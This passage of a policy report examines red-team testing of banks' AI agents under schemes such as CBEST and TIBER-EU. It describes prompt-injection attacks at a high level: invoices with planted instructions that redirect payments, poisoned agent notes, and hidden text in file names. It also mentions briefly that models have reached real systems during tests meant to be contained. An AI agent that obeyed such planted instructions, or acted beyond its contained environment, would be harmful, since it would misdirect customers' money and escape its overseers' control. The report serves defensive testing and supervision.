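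A test can show whether the agreed division of responsibilities works. The bank and its supplier could go through each missed step in the replay after a simulated attack and check which of them had agreed to cover it. If neither had, they have found a gap in the contract as well as in the agent. Supplier staff would have to take part in the replay, so the bank should also settle this in advance.

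### One weakness, many banks

The argument for a shared test starts from how few companies supply the models. In a worldwide survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). At least 33% therefore used both OpenAI's and Google's (76 + 57 − 100). The shares may have changed since the survey, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026 (Seers, 2026, *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*). They also include every kind of use, and two banks that use OpenAI may run different models for different jobs.

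A weakness in a popular model could affect many banks on the same day. Nikhil Rathi of the FCA said of shared providers that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", as Wraight reports. Attacks on agents also transfer well between models. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models.

The earlier formula for a planted invoice shows how much this could matter. The chance of loss was 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5%, where the first number is the chance that the agent obeys. A criminal who sent one such invoice to each of 40 banks using the same model could expect 40 × 0.005 = 0.2 successful thefts. If the criminal finds wording that the model obeys half the time, the chance of loss at each bank rises tenfold to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%, even though the banks have changed nothing. The expected number of thefts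 rises to two.

The same formula supports the reply that failures depend on each bank's tools and permissions. A bank whose payment system rejects every unlisted account would lose nothing to this invoice, however often the model followed the instructions in it, while a bank that lets its agent edit the list might lose money regularly. A shared test of the model can estimate how often it follows such instructions, but doesn't measure the controls and staff at a particular bank.

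The reply is a convincing argument against replacing banks' own tests with a shared one, but a weaker argument against any shared testing, since it would be wasteful for 40 banks to measure the same model separately. Much of that measuring can be done without a covert test. Developers already pay outside companies to attack their models, and banks could jointly ask the developers to add attacks worded like invoices and loan files.

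A pooled test is more useful when banks use the same finished agent, with the same tools and default permissions, because they then share more weaknesses. It can also test how the supplier responds, which no bank can test by itself. If invoices containing the same odd sentence reach nine banks in one morning, each bank sees only its own invoice, but the supplier may be able to see all nine. The testers could record how long the supplier takes to notice and to warn its customers.

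That only works if the supplier can examine the documents that banks send. Some banks have good confidentiality reasons for wanting their suppliers to keep no record of these documents, and a supplier that keeps nothing will struggle to connect the nine invoices. As a compromise, the supplier could scan each document for known attacks as it arrives and keep only a count of the matches. It could then warn the other banks about a sentence it already recognised, but it would probably miss a new one.

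## Is a threat-led test the right instrument?

A threat-led test can show whether an attack on an AI agent would get past all of a bank's defences, including its staff. It is a slow and expensive way to learn anything else about the agent. The published results of UK tests reveal plenty of weaknesses but don't establish whether such tests make banks safer. Several cheaper methods can be run more often to answer other questions about agents, but each misses something that a covert attack would reveal.

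### What the UK tests keep finding

The Bank of England (2025) and its fellow regulators reviewed 13 CBEST assessments. Testers got into firms' systems or moved around them by exploiting unpatched computers, passwords stored in spreadsheets, and accounts with more access than their users needed. Some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. Poorly tuned monitoring made it harder for firms to spot the early stages of an attack or data leaving their systems.

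For the first time, the regulators also counted the attackers' successful tactics, using the terms in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They identified 469, or about 36 per assessment. ATT&CK has far fewer than 36 tactics, so the count must include repeated uses or separate techniques. A success rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts.

The weaknesses themselves are easier to compare. The table shows which ones the regulators listed in 2025 and in the Bank of England's 2023 and 2024 editions.

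| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with too much access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passwords or other credentials left where others can find them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poorly separated networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure or inconsistent settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaps in monitoring or logging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Useful details revealed in job adverts or on social media | Yes | Yes | Yes |
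| No second login step on important systems | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Helpdesks that don't check callers properly | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

A weakness may have existed even if that year's list omits it. For instance, the 2025 edition recommends a second login step several times but doesn't list its absence as a finding.

The editions are so alike that American Banker's article on the 2025 results quoted several passages that appear in the 2024 edition. The mix-up hardly affects the article's argument that large UK firms still struggle with basic security.

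None of the five areas in the 2025 review concerns attacks on a firm's own AI. The regulators mention AI as something firms increasingly depend on and as a tool for sophisticated attackers. The 13 assessments therefore provide no public evidence about how well banks' agents resist manipulation.

### Do the tests make firms safer?

Readers can't tell from three years of similar findings whether the tests work, because each edition describes that year's participants as a group and doesn't follow any one firm from one test to the next. If 13 firms fixed everything the testers found, and 13 others with the same faults took the test the next year, the regulators would publish the same list again.

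Evidence from Japan is more discouraging because it concerns repeated tests at the same institutions. Kitahara reports that some institutions find the same vulnerabilities every year. One likely reason is that they repair only the system that was attacked, and the next year's testers find the same fault in another. The UK regulators similarly warn that "tactical fixes alone are insufficient". A bank could easily make this mistake with agents. For example, it might stop its payments agent from saving suppliers' claims as notes but let its customer-service agent keep saving whatever customers tell it.

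In 2023 the regulators found that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. Some firms had passwords that testers couldn't crack, and some removed the intruders before they could affect an important service. But mature firms may also have bigger budgets and better staff, so earlier tests may not explain their success. The 2024 and 2025 editions contain no comparable list of successes.

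Firms' scores for their day-to-day threat intelligence work did change, from among their lowest in 2023 and 2024 to their highest in 2025. The firms may have improved, or a different group may have taken part. Firms also score themselves, and in 2025 their scores exceeded their own targets in every area, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' findings on passwords.

A better measure would compare each firm's latest test with its previous one. Regulators could publish the share of firms in which testers found the same serious weakness in both tests, without naming the firms. They could start keeping this record for AI agents with the first tests.

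Evidence from the TIBER-EU programmes is mostly about procedure. The 2025 revision made purple teaming compulsory, in line with DORA, which suggests that the authorities think much of the benefit comes from what testers and defenders learn together after the test. That seems plausible, but the revision doesn't show that tested banks suffer fewer successful attacks.

### Time, money and accidents

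Kitahara puts the length of both TIBER-EU and CBEST tests at 9 to 12 months, which is shorter than the 60 weeks that the EU's deadlines add up to. The UK's STAR-FS scheme for other firms allows four to six weeks for the attack, while CBEST allows up to 14. Kitahara doubts that a test finished within a week should be called threat-led.

Prices are harder to find. Kitahara names cost as one of two root causes of inadequate tests in Japan, but gives no amounts. If the minimum external team of three worked full time for the minimum 12 weeks, the attack would take 3 × 12 × 5 = 180 person-days. At an assumed €1,500 per person-day, that would cost roughly €270,000. The bank would also have to pay for threat intelligence, preparation, reports and repairs, and for its control team's time over most of a year.

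The other root cause Kitahara identifies is fear of disrupting live systems. None of the three CBEST editions mentions a test that interrupted a service, but their purpose is to describe firms' weaknesses, so they probably wouldn't report accidents caused by testers. A yearly count of suspended tests and disrupted services would help banks judge the risk. It would be especially useful for tests of AI agents, because AI developers have already seen models reach real systems during tests that were meant to be contained.

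### Other ways to test an agent

The alternatives differ mainly in the kind of failure they can find. The costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Method | What it can detect | How often | Who sees the result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-led test | Whether an attack gets past the agent, the controls and the staff | About every three years in the EU | A few people at the bank, the testers and the authority | Very high |
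| Yearly testing under DORA | Weaknesses in one system, including planted instructions if the bank tries them | At least yearly | The bank, and its supervisor on request | Low to moderate |
| Model validation | Errors in normal work | Before use, then periodically | The bank's validators, and its supervisor on request | Moderate |
| Automated attacks on a copy | How often the agent obeys known or newly generated attacks | Weekly, or after each change | The bank's engineers | Low once set up |
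| Supervised trial | Problems in early use | Usually once, before wider use | The firm and the regulator | Moderate |
| Stress test | Disruption or market reactions across many firms | Occasionally | Authorities and participants, with general findings made public | High in total, moderate for each firm |

**Yearly testing** under DORA could include a week in which a specialist sends the agent planted invoices and looks for excessive permissions. But the bank decides how thorough the test is, and the test usually doesn't cover how defenders react.

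In **model validation**, people who didn't build a model check whether it works as intended. For the payments agent, they might replay 2,000 old invoices and compare its decisions with the clerks'. This can find errors that no attacker caused, which threat-led tests mostly miss. But an agent that handles 99.9% of old invoices correctly may still be easy to exploit, because a criminal will send only the kind it gets wrong.

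Validators could add hostile documents to their samples, but they seem to be under little pressure to do so. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority discussed AI with chief risk officers from some of the largest firms it supervises. The Bank of England's list of the topics discussed includes explainability, overfitting (when a model learns quirks of its training data), independent validation and monitoring, but not resistance to attack.

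Automated attacks are the cheapest way to notice that a supplier has changed the model. A bank that runs 300 a week would run 15,600 a year, which would cost €7,800 at an assumed 50 cents each, plus the time of an engineer to keep the test copy up to date. Even if the engineer cost ten times as much as the runs, the total would be less than a third of the red team's €270,000. However, the attacks would not show whether a clerk would question the eighth small invoice from the same supplier.

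### Trials under a regulator's eye

A regulator can also help a firm try out an agent before full release. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox gives firms real-world datasets, software and computing power for experiments. The FCA's AI Live Testing comes later, when a firm is ready to use its AI with real customers and wants to discuss the risks with the regulator while doing so. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has run a sandbox for generative AI since 2024, in which banks try out their systems with technical help and feedback from supervisors.

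These trials come at a better time than a threat-led test. If the payments agent's notes are easy to poison, the bank can redesign them before thousands of suppliers depend on the agent. Supervisors also see how agents work, which should help them ask better questions when they later approve the scope of a covert test.

Firms apply to take part in a trial, though, so a bank with a badly built agent can stay away. A trial also has no attacker unless someone includes one, so three months without an incident may mean that the agent is secure, or that no criminal knew about it. Regulators could fix this fairly cheaply by asking each participant to let a specialist attack its agent before the trial ends. The results would still go out of date as the agent changed.

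### Stress tests for AI

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. The Bank of England rejected that criticism in its April reply. By October it was considering a test of AI's effect on the sector, as Claims Journal reported in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank's 2027 operational stress test will include frontier AI.

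Other kinds of exercise are a closer fit than threat-led tests. Business Quarter reports that UK authorities planned to practise in December how they would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. In October the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group had simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider.

Such exercises can examine risks that a red team inside one bank can't. The Bank is working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when the agents might all react in the same way and deepen a market fall. Suppose 20 firms' agents each sell £50 million of bonds when the price drops by 2%. Testers at one firm would see an ordinary sale. Together the agents would sell £1 billion into a falling market, which could push the price down further and set off more sales. The simulations may also explore whether changing the goals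 that developers give the agents would prevent this.

A stress test can examine how banks would respond to a successful attack using planted instructions. Participants could assume that one sentence had redirected payments at ten banks that morning, then work out who would pause the agents and how customers would get paid. The Bank of England warned in November that common technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together, so this kind of scenario deserves a place in the 2027 test. It can't replace attacking the agents, because it wouldn't show whether the sentence would work at any of the ten banks.

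### Most firms would be left out

Threat-led tests reach few institutions. About 84 of the UK firms in the October survey used agents. At the 2025 rate of 13 CBEST assessments a year, testing each firm once would take more than six years, even if every assessment included an agent. Many of the 84 aren't important enough to the financial system for CBEST.

Lighter schemes help a little. STAR-FS is one, and the Dutch central bank has published another, Advanced Red Teaming (ART), for institutions that DORA doesn't require to run a threat-led test or that aren't ready for a full one. Kitahara also favours sharing threat intelligence across the sector, because smaller firms rarely face attackers interested only in them.

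For many small firms, however, even a lighter covert test would be the wrong choice. Kitahara sees little point in one while ordinary tests still find many serious faults. A small lender would learn more from a week of attacks on a copy of its agent. It could also hold an afternoon tabletop exercise, in which managers talk through an incident. They might discover, for example, that nobody on duty at weekends is allowed to switch the agent off. American Banker reports that the US Treasury has helped to offer such exercises to small banks.

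The shortage of testers who understand agents is another reason to limit covert tests to the largest firms. Regulators could keep those specialists for such tests and let automated tools do the repetitive work elsewhere. Small firms would get less assurance, but they also have less money to lose and fewer customers to harm. This argument fails if hundreds of small firms buy the same agent, in which case someone should test the supplier.

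### Shouldn't banks fix the basics first?

The CBEST findings strongly support this objection. A bank that keeps passwords in spreadsheets has more urgent problems than hidden text in invoices, since criminals still break into financial firms by much older methods. Testing an agent also takes time that testers could spend on the helpdesk.

But several of the basic failings also make agents dangerous. If the payments agent runs under an account with too much access, a planted instruction can do more damage. An office assistant that searches shared folders will find the spreadsheet of passwords much faster than an intruder opening files one at a time. If a bank's development and live systems are poorly separated, a hijacked coding agent may reach the payment software. Fixing these faults protects the bank from both conventional attacks and attacks through agents, and an agent scenario may give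 the board a new reason to pay for the work.

The objection also matters less when the bank has to run a test anyway, because adding a few prepared invoices to an existing scenario costs far less than commissioning a separate test. A sensible compromise would be to include the agent in the next test if it can release payments or change customers' records, even if older findings remain open. If it only drafts memos, the bank should spend the time on its helpdesk instead.

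### Secret results

Outsiders can't see how any individual bank performed. American Banker lists this and the lack of equivalent tests in the United States among the reasons it is hard to judge whether British or American banks have better security. Secrecy also slows learning about agents. If testers find that a popular product follows instructions hidden in file names, other banks using it may not hear about it for a year, and then only as a general remark about weak controls.

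Publishing each bank's failures would be worse, at least until the bank had fixed them. The G7's principles for threat-led testing instead make the authorities responsible for collecting common findings and sharing them with the sector. The CBEST reviews do this, and the regulators could add details such as how many tests included an agent, how many different attacks the testers tried, and whether the model, a control or a person stopped them. With only 13 assessments a year, the regulators would have to combine some categories to avoid identifying a firm.

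Urgent findings need a faster route. In July the Bank launched a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum with the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and financial firms that have access to advanced models. Testers could share warnings about agents through it, if the tested bank agrees and isn't named. But a small insurer whose agent runs on an older model may need the warning most, and it probably isn't a member.

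### A good result can reassure too much

A board may interpret the outcome as a pass, even though European authorities don't describe it as one. In Japan, the security staff at one institution told management only that "the results were favorable", although the test had found problems that could seriously affect the business. Another security department left out serious findings because they resembled earlier ones. Kitahara warns that directors who don't know about a test's shortcuts, such as telling the defenders in advance, can draw the wrong conclusion from a good result.

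Agents make such mistakes more likely. A finding that the testers did not hijack the payments agent may rest on only ten invoices, sent to a model that the supplier replaced a month later. The report to the board should put such details next to the result and name any agent that the testers did not attack. A director's involvement would help, and ART requires a board member on the control team.

Kitahara notes that an institution may also play down a weakness because the testers had received information that a real attacker wouldn't have. A bank could make the same objection about testers who practised on a copy of its agent. Sometimes the objection would be fair. To check, the testers could repeat the attack using only what an outsider could learn, ideally during the purple teaming, when they no longer have to hide and can easily try again.
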